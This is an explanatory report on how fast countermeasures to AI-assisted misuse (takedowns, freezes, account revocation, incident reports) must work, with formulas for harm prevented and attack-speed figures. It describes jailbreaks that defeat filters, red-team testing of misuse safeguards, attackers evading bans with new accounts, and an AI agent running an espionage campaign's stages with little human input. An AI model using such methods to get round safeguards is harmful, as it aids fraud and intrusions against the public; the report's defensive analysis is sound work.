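# Response latency in AI misuse: how fast takedowns, freezes, access revocation and incident reports must work

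## What response latency means and which responses it covers

Response latency is the time between the start of a harmful act and when a countermeasure takes effect. In artificial intelligence (AI) misuse, the harmful act might be fraud, theft or a break-in that someone carries out with an AI model's help, and the countermeasure might come from a bank, a web host or the company that runs the model. Banks and web hosts measured such times long before today's AI models. Response latency matters more now because attackers can automate work that once took people days, while many countermeasures still require a person to read an alert and decide what to do.

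An invented attack on a bank's customers shows the parts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | A fraudster asks an AI model for a copy of a bank's login page and a text message that links to it |
| 09:40 | The first customer types a password into the fake page |
| 11:10 | An alert reaches the bank's fraud team |
| 13:10 | The head of the team orders a response; requests go to the web host and the AI developer |
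| 13:25 | The host removes the page from one server |
| 14:00 | The host removes the last copy from a second server, and the developer closes the fraudster's account |

The harm starts at 09:40 and the response takes full effect at 14:00, so the response latency is 4 hours 20 minutes. It is the sum of three delays.

Detection delay runs from the start of the harm until someone able to act learns of it, which in this case took an hour and a half. A signal that nobody reads does not end the delay. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), which designs protection for nuclear sites, teaches this rule as "no assessment = no detection."

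Decision delay is the time from detection until someone with authority orders a response, which here is two hours. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) advises AI developers to decide in advance which events should trigger a restriction and who may order it, so that staff don't have to work both out during an attack.

Execution delay is the time from the order until the response has taken effect everywhere it needs to. In the example, this delay is 50 minutes because the page had a second copy.

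A perfect alarm would have saved this bank an hour and a half but left the other 2 hours 50 minutes unchanged. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that when a person has to notice, evaluate, escalate and act, no tuning will make those steps fast enough for an attack that lasts seconds. The alternative for such attacks is inline blocking, an automatic check that can stop a request or output before delivery. If the AI developer's filter had caught the request at 09:00, there would have been no latency to measure, because response latency concerns only what the filters miss.

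### Time in misuse threat models

A misuse threat model describes how someone could do serious harm with an AI system: the actor, the capability they would use, the route from there to harm, and the safeguards in the way. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, asks developers to list similar "threat profiles" before training begins. For each profile, developers then estimate how likely and how large the harm would be, given existing barriers. Neither estimate includes how long the harm takes or how soon anyone could stop it. Much later, the draft mentions time-sensitive misuse when it suggests that developers consider holding drills.

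Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) asks similar questions (which capabilities, which actors, what they would do, how much damage to expect) and aims to block bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities. Both documents mainly serve decisions about release, where it is natural to ask whether a safeguard holds. How fast someone can react when a safeguard fails becomes a question after release, and far fewer people have worked on it. In 2023, O'Brien and his co-authors found very little public work on interventions after deployment. Nearly three years later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still judged existing incident-response models a poor fit for the most advanced AI and called for exercises and tested playbooks.

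One exception is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting. This one includes the claim that the developer will correct a deployment within one month of seeing risk rise towards a set limit, so evaluators must forecast risk a month ahead and the forecast must stay below the limit. The logic is sound and would work with any reaction time, but the month is, in the paper's words, "an arbitrary stand-in" for whatever a real developer could manage. The month also applies to the general level of risk, which might rise, for instance, after a new trick for evading safeguards has spread. The threat model counts an effort as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it, which excludes a fraud that starts and ends in one morning.

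Physical security models have centred on time for decades. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a training course on protecting nuclear material, teaches analysts to break a theft into steps, time each one, and compare the time the thieves still need with the time the guards need to arrive. In one exercise, the theft takes 130 seconds and the guards need 50 seconds to arrive. They arrive in time if the alarm sounds when the thieves get through the building door, with 75 seconds left, but not if it sounds once the thieves have gathered the material, with 35 seconds left.

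In a second exercise, a theft takes 155 seconds, the guards need 140 seconds to respond, and the course rates the protection very low. The site then adds cameras, a second door and restraints on the containers. The guards still need 140 seconds, but the theft now takes 240, with 160 remaining after the alarm at the building door, and the rating rises to very high. So a defender who cannot shorten the response may be able to lengthen the attack. Winn Schwartau applied this reasoning to computer security in the 1990s, arguing that protection must last longer than detection and reaction together.

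The analogy is limited because a theft of nuclear material succeeds or fails as a whole, while people fall victim to a fake login page one at a time. Even a late response protects later visitors.

### Takedown, freeze, revocation and report

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies how organisations have responded to real AI incidents. The responses include investigations, paused product launches, withdrawal from a country and flat denial, which does nothing to mitigate harm. When an attack is under way, the four that matter most are takedowns, freezes, access revocation and incident reports.

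A takedown removes a website, server or piece of content so that victims can no longer reach it. Whoever runs the infrastructure has the power to do this. Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, studied the removal of phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to collect passwords. The request had to go to a free web-hosting company, the administrator of a hacked machine, or the registrar that sold the domain name, depending on how the criminals had set up the page. Police and courts seldom took part, and no law prescribed what a request should contain.

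A takedown keeps new victims away, but it does not recover the passwords that earlier victims typed in or stop the criminals from putting up another page. In Moore and Clayton's data, attackers broke back into about 22 per cent of the hacked machines within 24 weeks. The return time is how long an attacker needs to resume after a cut-off, and a short one can cancel the benefit of a fast takedown. Removal can also deprive the police of evidence. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reports of child sexual abuse images, at one stage told the police about UK sites two days before it told the internet providers, because providers had become so quick to delete material.

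A freeze blocks the movement of money or tokens without deciding who owns them, which gives someone time to establish ownership. Banks can freeze accounts they hold. In cryptocurrency, an exchange can freeze coins it holds for customers, and the companies that issued some tokens can freeze those tokens. A freeze cannot reach money that has already left, and fraudsters arrange for it to leave quickly. Moore and Clayton describe how they use spam email to recruit "money mules", who accept a stolen sum into their own accounts, keep a share and forward the rest by an irrevocable transfer. Banks often reversed the first transfer once they detected it, but the onward payment could not be recovered, so the mule bore the loss. A freeze must therefore take effect before the mule forwards the money.

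Revocation ends an account's or key's access to an AI model. Only the company that controls access, usually the developer, can revoke it. Revocation is at the narrow end of a range of measures: blocking particular users, limiting how many requests they can make, switching off features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. The wider measures stop more attackers but also hurt more legitimate customers. In one of the scenarios O'Brien and colleagues describe in setting out this range, the developer limits everyone's hourly requests but exempts pre-approved emergency services and energy companies.

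Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that revokes access in stages. It temporarily suspends a user after repeated suspicious requests, then issues a warning and finally a ban if the requests continue. If the user's record is bad enough, a human reviews it and reports the user to the authorities. These stages protect users whom the filter has wrongly flagged, but they lengthen the decision delay.

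Revocation stops the fraudster from getting more help from that model through that account. The fraudster keeps the pages and code the model has already produced and may return under another name, so the developer in this example also checks users' identities. Revocation also does not work on open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and run them on a private machine. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that once weights are widely available, the options for rolling a model back are "severely limited".

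An incident report is an account of what has happened, given to a regulator, another company or the public. Anyone who knows about the incident can make one, and some laws require particular companies to do so. A report ends the detection delay for its recipient but does not itself stop the misuse. The recipient still has to decide on a response and carry it out, and may have no power to do either. Tech Policy Press (2024) noted that the US law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure requires reports but no comprehensive plan for responding.

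A report is useful when its recipient controls something the sender does not. An AI developer can close an account, for example, but cannot remove a fake bank page the account's owner has put online elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a usual order in which the company disrupted each operation on its own service, strengthened its safeguards with what it had learned, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate. The public account appeared on 10 September 2026 and covers disruptions going back to December 2025. Other developers can use it to recognise similar patterns, but with a delay of up to nine months, only the private sharing could be quick enough to help against an attack in progress.

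### When the clock starts

The invented attack on the bank has a response latency of 4 hours 20 minutes, but the organisations involved could truthfully publish quite different figures. The response took 5 hours if counted from the first request to the AI model. The bank could count from its own alert and report 2 hours 50 minutes. The web host first heard of the page at 13:10, so it could report 50 minutes, or 15 minutes if it stopped counting when the first server went offline.

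Real figures differ in the same way. In *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?*, Netcraft, a company that sells takedowns, reports a median phishing takedown time of 33 minutes. One measure defined in Netcraft's *The Ultimate Guide to Domain Takedown Services in 2026* runs from detection or confirmation until the site first becomes unavailable in any channel or region. If the 33 minutes follow that definition, they leave out all the time before detection and any copies still online elsewhere. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2007) found a median of 20 hours, measured from when PhishTank, a public collection of phishing reports, first received a report of the site, whether or not the impersonated bank knew about it. Even that report may come after the first victim. Takedowns may well have become faster since 2007,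 but we can't tell by how much from these two figures.

Other measures cover only part of the response. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives a median "dwell time" of 14 days for the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Dwell time runs from the break-in to its discovery, so it measures only detection delay and excludes the time needed to expel the intruder. *AIR* (2026) describes an experimental system that handles incidents caused by AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). The system starts timing when one of its rules triggers, then records how long it takes to confirm the incident, to contain and repair the damage, and to write a new rule against a repeat. None of the three times reflects harm done before the first rule triggered.

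Comparing two response times, or holding anyone to one, requires knowing which event starts the clock and which event stops it. A figure reported with neither is of little use for setting a target.

The meaning of a latency figure also depends on whether it is a median or a mean. Half the cases took less time than the median and half took more. The mean is the total time divided by the number of cases, and a few very slow cases, called the tail, can pull it far above the median. If five fake pages stay up for 1, 1, 2, 3 and 93 hours, the median is 2 hours and the mean is 20. Response times often follow this pattern. In the 2007 data the median was 20 hours and the mean 62. In the 2008 study, 395 phishing pages on free web hosts had a median lifetime of zero, because most had gone before the researchers could visit them, and a mean of 47.6 hours. The company that the pages impersonated knew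 about 240 of them, which lasted 4.3 hours on average. The 155 it had missed lasted 114.7 hours on average and accounted for about 95 per cent of the total hours online, which the median of zero does not reflect.

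## Calculating how much harm a given response time prevents

A defender who knows which events start and stop the clock can estimate how much harm a given response time prevents. The formula depends on whether the harm comes from a single attack that runs its course, an attack that yields nothing unless it finishes, an attacker who keeps coming back, or something that spreads by itself. In all four formulas, T is the response latency.

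### Harm from a single attack

Suppose the fraudster with the fake bank page puts up one page and never returns. The harm curve, F, gives the share of the attack's total harm that has happened by each moment. If F(4 hours) is 0.6, then 60 per cent of the customers who would ever have fallen for the page have typed in their passwords within four hours. No later response can undo that part, so a response at time T averts at most

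1 − F(T)

of the harm, which is 40 per cent in this example.

The curve showing how harm builds up over time has to come from data. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) measured one for engagement with about two million Facebook posts by US news publishers around the Capitol riot of January 2021. They found that 90 per cent of likes, shares and comments came within 30 hours of posting. In the three weeks before the riot, the posts that disappeared had lasted a median of 21 hours. By comparing them with surviving posts from the same pages, the researchers estimated that removal had prevented 21.2 per cent of the engagement they would otherwise have received. From 12 January, older posts began to disappear too, and removing those that had been up for more than 30 hours prevented 0.60 per cent of their engagement.

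These estimates favour Facebook because the data came from one check a day, so a post could stay up for almost a day after it was last recorded. A follow-up, *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025), named the measure "prevented dissemination" and estimated it at 24 to 30 per cent for news posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian.

Harm also varies widely between cases. Of the 3,843 posts removed before the riot, 61 had gone viral, and these accounted for 44.8 per cent of the engagement. Removing a viral post prevented 7,289 interactions on average, compared with 151 for an ordinary one, yet the viral posts stayed up longer. A team with too few reviewers would prevent more harm by handling cases in order of expected future harm than in order of arrival.

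The rule includes the words "at most" because a response may only partly work. If it stops a share e of the remaining harm, it averts e × (1 − F(T)). In the example, if a second copy of the page keeps 30 per cent of the visitors, the benefit falls from 40 per cent to 28. The result also depends on which harm is counted. If the harm is stolen money rather than stolen passwords, the curve rises later, and a bank that resets the passwords at four hours may still save most of the money.

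When response times vary, a defender has to average 1 − F(T) over all of them. Truong, Kim and colleagues did this in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), using a simulated social network in which each illegal post had the same chance of removal at every step. With an average delay below nine hours, removal cut the amount of illegal content, the number of people who saw it and the number of viewings by roughly 95 to 100 per cent. With an average delay of one day, it cut the number of viewers and viewings by only about 60 per cent. With an average delay beyond 46 days, it had almost no effect on the amount of illegal content in circulation.

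The 60 per cent looks much better than the 21 per cent measured on Facebook. One likely reason is that removal in the simulation deletes every reshared copy at once. Another is that the simulated delays are random with a one-day average, so half the posts are removed within 17 hours.

The researchers also estimated real delays from records that platforms file under European law. These averaged from 6 days on TikTok to 286 days on YouTube. The same platforms mostly report acting within a day of a notice. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from detection, which a legal deadline that starts with the notice cannot shorten.

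### Attacks that need uninterrupted time

An intruder who needs three hours to find and copy a database gets nothing if the defender expels them after two. Let D be the time such an attack needs. If every response took exactly the same time, the attack would fail whenever T was shorter than D and succeed otherwise, as in the exercises with stolen nuclear material. Real response times vary, and the simplest assumption is that they follow an exponential distribution with mean m. This means that a response is equally likely to arrive in the next minute however long the attack has already been running. The attack then succeeds with probability

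exp(−D/m)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. For D = 3 hours, the attack succeeds 88 per cent of the time if the mean response time is 24 hours, and 5 per cent of the time if it is one hour.

In *Simulating Cyber Attacks, Defenses, and Consequences*, Cohen (1999) used simulations to report how detection and reaction times changed attackers' success. The formula follows from Lohn's *Defense in Depth* (2019), which models an attacker breaking through a series of defences, each of which takes some time. If the defender discovers intruders at a constant rate, the chance of getting past one defence unnoticed is exp(−rate × time), and the chance of getting past all of them is the product of these terms. This product is exp(−D/m), where D is the total time and m is the mean time to discovery. Lohn chose the exponential distribution because it fits when there is no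 reason to think that the attacker becomes easier or harder to detect as the attack goes on. In this model, doubling the number of defences lowers the risk as much as doubling the time each one takes or halving the mean time to discovery.

Lohn's rate, m, covers only discovery. Extending it to cover the whole response latency is convenient but less accurate, because decision and execution take some minimum time. For example, if the mean response takes one hour and no response takes less than 30 minutes, the formula gives a 30-minute attack a 61 per cent chance of success, although it would always succeed.

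The formula also understates the attacker's chances when a few responses are very slow. Truong and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted short takedown delays reasonably well but understated the long ones. If a defender takes an average of 20 minutes to deal with 90 per cent of attacks and an average of seven hours to deal with the other 10 per cent, the overall mean is still one hour. The formula gives an attack that needs ten hours about a one in 22,000 chance of success, but against this defender the chance is about one in 42.

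D varies too. Outkin, Schulz and colleagues (2021) used a game-theoretic model of multi-step attacks, in which the time for each step is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on both sides' strategies and capabilities. This variation helps the attacker. If half of all attacks take one hour and half take five, the average is three hours, but 19 per cent succeed against a mean response time of one hour, compared with 5 per cent if every attack took three hours.

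Attackers can also shorten D once they expect a cut-off. Their success rate depends only on the ratio of D to m, so if an attacker finishes the three-hour job in 18 minutes, the defender needs a mean response time of six minutes to hold that rate at 5 per cent. How far AI will shorten attacks differs from step to step. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that network scans already run automatically, phishing has to wait for people to respond, and a disk encrypts at the same speed whoever gives the command. Defenders can also slow attacks down, for instance by limiting transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Many attackers go slowly to avoid setting off alerts. For them, a longer D comes with a longer m, so the formula overstates how well the defender does.

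### Many attacks and one review queue

AI also makes it cheaper to run many attacks at once. If N attacks are independent of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − exp(−D/m))^N

With D = 3 hours and m = 1 hour, a single attack succeeds 5 per cent of the time, but among 100 attacks at least one succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. To bring the chance of any success back to 5 per cent, the defender has to cut the mean response from 60 minutes to about 24. The defender therefore needs to respond only two and a half times as fast to handle a hundred times as many attacks at the same overall risk. Lohn finds a similar result for layers of defence. In one of his examples, about 20 layers hold off millions of independent attacks, and holding off trillions would not take many more.

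Assuming that attempts succeed or fail independently is pessimistic for most past attacks, because copies of the same worm tend to all fail or all succeed against a given target, and a single fix stops them all. Lohn worries that AI agents could make each attempt different.

A more serious problem for the defender is that the formula keeps m fixed while N rises. If one team handles all the alerts, more attacks mean longer waits. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models this link explicitly, with review times that depend on which posts are sent to human reviewers.

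A standard queueing formula shows how sharply the delay can grow. Suppose alerts arrive at random, the time to handle one follows an exponential distribution, and the team takes them in order. The time from alert to response is then also exponential, with a mean in hours of 1 divided by the difference between the number of alerts the team can handle per hour and the number that arrive. For a team that can handle ten an hour, leaving out any delay before the alert, the figures are:

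| Alerts arriving per hour | Mean response time | Chance that a three-hour attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | Below 0.001% |
| 9 | 1 hour | 5% |
| 9.8 | 5 hours | 55% |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 74% |

Less than one extra alert an hour raises the attacker's chance of success from 5 to 74 per cent. At ten or more an hour, the backlog grows without limit. An attacker who understands this can send decoys, and a defender who measured response times in a quiet month will underestimate how long responses take when alerts increase. Raising the threshold for an alert shortens the queue but lets more attacks through undetected. Lohn suggests that defenders could use AI to check alerts, which would let them keep sensitive thresholds without being overwhelmed by false positives.

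### Attackers who return

A fraudster whose account is closed can open another. Let R be the return time, and suppose the attacker does harm at a steady rate while active. Each cycle consists of a time T in which the attacker is active and a time R in which they are not. Compared with no response at all, the long-run reduction in harm is

R/(T + R)

If an attacker needs one hour to return, responding in 21 days reduces harm by 0.2 per cent, while responding in 10 minutes reduces it by 86 per cent.

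The share of harm prevented again depends only on the ratio of T to R. When T equals R, the defender prevents half the harm. Preventing 90 per cent requires T to be one-ninth of R, so if the attacker takes one hour to return, the defender has to respond in 6 minutes 40 seconds. The defender can get the same result by keeping T at one hour and raising R to nine hours, for example with stricter identity checks on new accounts.

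When times vary, T and R in this formula are means, and using medians instead can be badly misleading. The 395 phishing pages on free hosts that Moore and Clayton studied had a median lifetime of zero, which would suggest that takedowns prevented all the harm. Their mean lifetime was 47.6 hours, which gives a reduction of 2 per cent if R is one hour.

The formula fails when attackers prepare for the cut-off. A fraudster with a spare account ready has a return time close to zero, so even a 10-minute response prevents almost no harm. An attacker may also work faster while the account lasts. If they commit an hour's worth of fraud in each 10 minutes of access, the reduction falls from 86 per cent to 14 per cent, measured against the harm they would have done at their old pace.

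Some attackers open the next account without waiting for the last one to be closed. Lohn's 2019 model describes a similar contest, in which an attacker keeps breaking defences while the defender keeps finding and repairing them. The number of broken defences levels off at the time the defender needs to find and repair one, divided by the time the attacker needs to find and break one. By the same calculation, a fraudster who opens one account every hour will have 504 open at once if the response takes 21 days, but an average of one-sixth of an account if it takes 10 minutes. With N attackers, the number is N times as large. Lohn concludes that organisations with many attackers cannot sustain this contest unless they both impose long delays on attackers and find and repair broken defences quickly.

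### Harm that spreads

A worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, causes more harm the more machines it has already reached. If the number of victims doubles every d hours, one victim at the start becomes

2^(T/d)

victims by the time of the response. With a doubling time of one hour, a response after 5 hours finds 32 victims and a response after 10 hours finds 1,024. Each hour saved halves the number, whether it comes from faster detection, a faster decision or faster execution.

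Responding faster matters far more when harm doubles every hour than when an attacker keeps returning. For an attacker who takes one hour to return, cutting the response time from 24 hours to one hour raises the reduction in harm from 4 per cent to 50 per cent. When harm doubles every hour, the same cut lowers the number of victims from 16.8 million to two.

That last number assumes that there are 16.8 million potential victims. Growth slows as a worm runs out of vulnerable machines, and a faster response prevents almost no infections if it still comes after the worm has reached nearly all of them. The formula also assumes that the response stops all further spread. If the defender cleans 90 per cent of the infected machines but the worm can still spread from the rest, the outbreak returns to its previous size after 3.3 doublings, or 3 hours 20 minutes in this example.

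A harmful online post usually leads to fewer than one further post on average, so the chain dies out. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, calculated how much a removal deadline reduces this kind of spread. Let n be the average number of further harmful posts that one post directly produces. Each of these produces n more on average, so the whole chain averages 1 + n + n² + …, or 1/(1 − n), posts. If the platform removes every post at age T, each produces a smaller number, n_T, and the chain shrinks to 1/(1 − n_T). With n = 0.8 and n_T = 0.7, it shrinks from 5 posts to 3.3, so preventing an eighth of the direct follow-ups reduces the total by a third.

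In the model, a slow response can prevent a larger share of harm when content spreads strongly. Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to Twitter posts under two hashtags. Posts with #climatescam typically drew half their direct reactions within 7.5 minutes, and those with #americafirst within 14 minutes. Removal after 24 hours would still have cut harmful posts by 29 per cent for the first hashtag and 13 per cent for the second. The #climatescam posts had longer chains, with n at 0.75 against 0.44, so each prevented post also prevented more descendants. The fitted curves also have long tails, so some reactions come late enough for removal to prevent them. These reductions assume that the platform finds and removes every harmful descendant on the same schedule, which is hard when most of the delay comes before detection.

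### A safety case with response time as a premise

Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which includes a one-month risk forecast, adds response time to a threat model for AI misuse. It takes the developer's risk limit as given. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes defining such limits in terms of expected harm, with a separate estimate of the harm that would happen without AI, so that outsiders can compare companies.

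To estimate the risk, the developer needs a time-cost curve, p(t), which gives the probability that a novice who spends time t on an attempt at large-scale harm will succeed. A second curve, f(t), describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. With a attempts a year and an expected damage of H for each success, the yearly risk is

a × H × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the chance of success averaged over novices with different amounts of patience. The developer calculates this risk for a world without the AI assistant and for one with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the "uplift", the risk that the assistant adds.

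The model represents safeguards as extra time a novice needs. Suppose that with an unprotected assistant a novice needs eight weeks and 40 answered requests to reach a 10 per cent chance of success. If safeguards add 12 weeks to the time needed to get those answers, the novice reaches the same 10 per cent chance after 20 weeks. If 30 per cent of novices would persist for eight weeks and 5 per cent for 20, the safeguards cause five out of six of the novices who would have reached that chance to give up first.

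The developer measures the lost time with a red team, a group of people it pays to get harmful requests past the safeguards. Actual bans would keep interrupting this work, so the system only notifies team members when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team determines how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust that figure to account for illegal methods the team cannot use.

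The added time is effectively a return time. How quickly the developer bans people also matters, though less visibly, because it determines how many harmful answers each account yields. Suppose getting a new account takes three days' work. If the developer closes each account after four harmful answers, a novice who needs 40 has to replace nine accounts and loses 27 days. If each account lasts for 20 answers, the novice replaces only one and loses three days.

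As another safeguard, the developer retrains the assistant and the filters every 24 hours on jailbreaks it has collected, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. It collects them from its own filters, the internet and people it pays to report them. An appendix to the safety case addresses a problem this schedule creates for the test. A novice who finds a jailbreak that works on any request can use only a few answers before the next update, because they spend the rest of the day on other parts of the project. A red team member has no other work and could get through the whole list of requests in that time, so the test would make the updates look nearly useless.

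The proposed solution is to update during the test every 24 hours or after a fixed number of successful requests, whichever comes first. The number is the most that a novice could benefit from in a day, which the safety case sets at three. At that rate, a project of 40 requests would take at least 14 jailbreaks if the developer closed each one within a day. If jailbreaks are rare, the developer can also give several team members variations of the same jailbreak to make the measurement from each discovery more reliable.

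The result depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker can use only three answers a day. More frequent updates make the red team's work harder, so if real attackers could use 30 answers a day, the test would overstate how well the safeguards hold. A person who has to read each answer and act on it may well be limited to three, but an automated attack on computer systems would not be. The 24-hour figure also excludes the time it takes to detect a jailbreak, and one that the filters miss and nobody reports can keep working for months.

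### How a shorter reaction time permits a higher risk

Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards to check whether a one-month response is fast enough. Novices start their attempts at random times, and at some point a jailbreak appears that works on every request. Novices already partway through keep their progress and continue as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant. Because attempts take a long time, risk climbs gradually. With the example's parameters, it crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears, which leaves enough time for a one-month response. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people try. A widely publicised one could attract more people, and risk would then cross the limit sooner.

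The forecast and the reaction time together determine how much risk the developer may run today. Suppose the limit is $100 million of expected damage a year, and in the worst case the yearly figure would rise by $20 million a month after the safeguards failed. A developer that needs a month to react must keep its current estimate at or below $80 million, while one that can react in a week may go up to about $95 million. At a current estimate of $90 million, only the slower developer has to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access.

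The faster developer's customers benefit, but the public does not become safer. Both developers stay below the same limit, and the faster one runs a higher risk in ordinary times. A regulator who accepts this trade-off would want proof that the faster developer can respond within a week. Clymer and colleagues recommend drills before deployment, so that developers can be confident of meeting their planned response time.

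The proof would also need to specify when the week begins. One version of the claim in the safety case gives the developer a month after identifying the rise in risk, but a footnote says the month covers both noticing the risk and reducing it. In the example, if the red team finds a jailbreak half a month after attackers do and the developer then takes a month to react, the developer has to forecast a month and a half ahead, and the highest permitted estimate drops from $80 million to $70 million. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the safety case, suggests keeping the risk estimate current through continuous testing or a standing reward for reported jailbreaks.

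Clymer and colleagues say that a response time of a month would be too slow if harm can follow a jailbreak within days, and they leave fast threats as an open question. By the formula for uninterrupted attacks, an attack that needs three days has a 90 per cent chance of success when the mean response time is 30 days. To hold that chance to 5 per cent, the developer would have to respond within a day on average.

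## How fast AI-assisted attacks run

Estimating how much harm a response prevents requires knowing how long an attack takes and how long the attacker needs to resume after being cut off. The main published figures come from AI developers' case studies and from cybersecurity vendors, and none compares similar attacks with and without AI. AI may shorten each attack, let one attacker run more attacks at once, or help attackers recover faster after detection. The evidence is strongest for more simultaneous attacks and weakest for faster recovery.

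### From first access to theft

Anthropic's September 2026 account of misuse of its Claude models gives timings for a few attacks in which the attackers certainly used AI. In one, criminals started with a single stolen developer token, a credential that lets software log in, and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. In another, attackers went from first access to bulk data theft at a business software company within hours. Anthropic linked both attacks to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. For breaches like these, Anthropic puts the attack cycle time, from first access to theft or damage, at two to three hours.

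Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical of misuse. It also doesn't say how long a comparable attack takes without AI. The operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the model. Without the model, they might have needed days or failed, but we can't tell which from these cases.

Security companies have timed many more intrusions, though their averages mix attackers who used AI with attackers who did not. CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting intruders, measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first access to their move onto a second system. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes breakouts in 2025 as 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) measures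 the time to data theft in more than 750 incidents. Palo Alto Networks and Google, which owns Mandiant, both sell security products and help after a breach.

| Interval | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to a second system, average for criminal intrusions | 29 minutes (2025) | About 48 minutes (2024) | CrowdStrike |
| First access to data theft, fastest quarter of intrusions | 72 minutes | 285 minutes a year before | Palo Alto Networks |
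| First access to hand-off to a second criminal group, median | 22 seconds (2025) | More than 8 hours (2022) | Kutscher |

The 72-minute figure applies to the fastest 25 per cent of intrusions, according to the press release in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), so most intrusions took longer. In its own summary, Palo Alto Networks attributes the figure only to "the fastest cases". The incidents date from October 2024 to September 2025.

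The 22-second hand-off time applies to even fewer cases. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which steals data or demands a ransom. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, such hand-offs occurred in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. They became faster because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, which doesn't require AI.

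All three measures fell sharply, which is good evidence that attacks have become faster. The evidence that AI caused this is much weaker. Palo Alto Networks attributes the change to AI, which it has seen attackers use for reconnaissance, phishing and writing scripts. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and organisational failures.

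Attackers can also be fast without a language model. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that deceives people by telephone and in one case went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Anthropic's three-hour case looks slow by comparison, although gaining full control of a cloud system is a bigger job than reaching a second machine. AI may do more to increase the number of people who can approach the fastest times than to shorten those times. The attackers in Anthropic's intrusion cases used its less capable models, so their times are probably not the fastest that current AI allows.

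Under the formula for uninterrupted attacks, defenders can hold the chance of success to 5 per cent if their average response time is one hour for a three-hour attack, 24 minutes for a 72-minute attack and 100 seconds for a five-minute attack. Breakout time is a less strict limit, because an intruder who has reached a second system may not have taken anything yet.

### Where in an attack people use AI

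A larger study from Anthropic, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches what each account holder did to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 are a subset of those the company banned.

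Of these account holders, 560 (67 per cent) used AI to write malicious software. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move between systems inside a victim's network, the step that breakout time measures. Most of the help therefore came during preparation, before first access. If AI cuts a month of preparation to a day, breakout time won't show it, and the defender will notice only that attacks come more often.

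Attackers used AI more inside networks as the year went on. From the first half of the year to the second, the use of AI to find accounts in a compromised system rose by 8.9 per cent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent. The share of account holders the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent. Better detection may explain part of that rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.

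The risk score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact. Neither this score nor the number of methods used measures an attack's speed. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 methods, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The campaign stood out because an AI agent carried out one stage after another with little human input. The catalogue has no entry for this behaviour, which probably affects an attack's speed more than any other.

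### From a published flaw to an attack

Software flaws are often disclosed before attackers exploit them, which gives users time to install a fix or add other protection. The time between disclosure and the first attack isn't part of response latency, because it comes before the harm, but when it shrinks, more attacks succeed and need a response. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announces the company's annual study of data breaches, reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 31 per cent of breaches, putting flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time.

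Estimates of the interval differ widely. Kutscher gives a mean of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attackers struck, on average, a week before a fix existed. For flaws with published, working attack code, CrowdStrike found that 88 per cent of the exploitation it saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found a median of 80 days from a flaw's official publication to the first known attack. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

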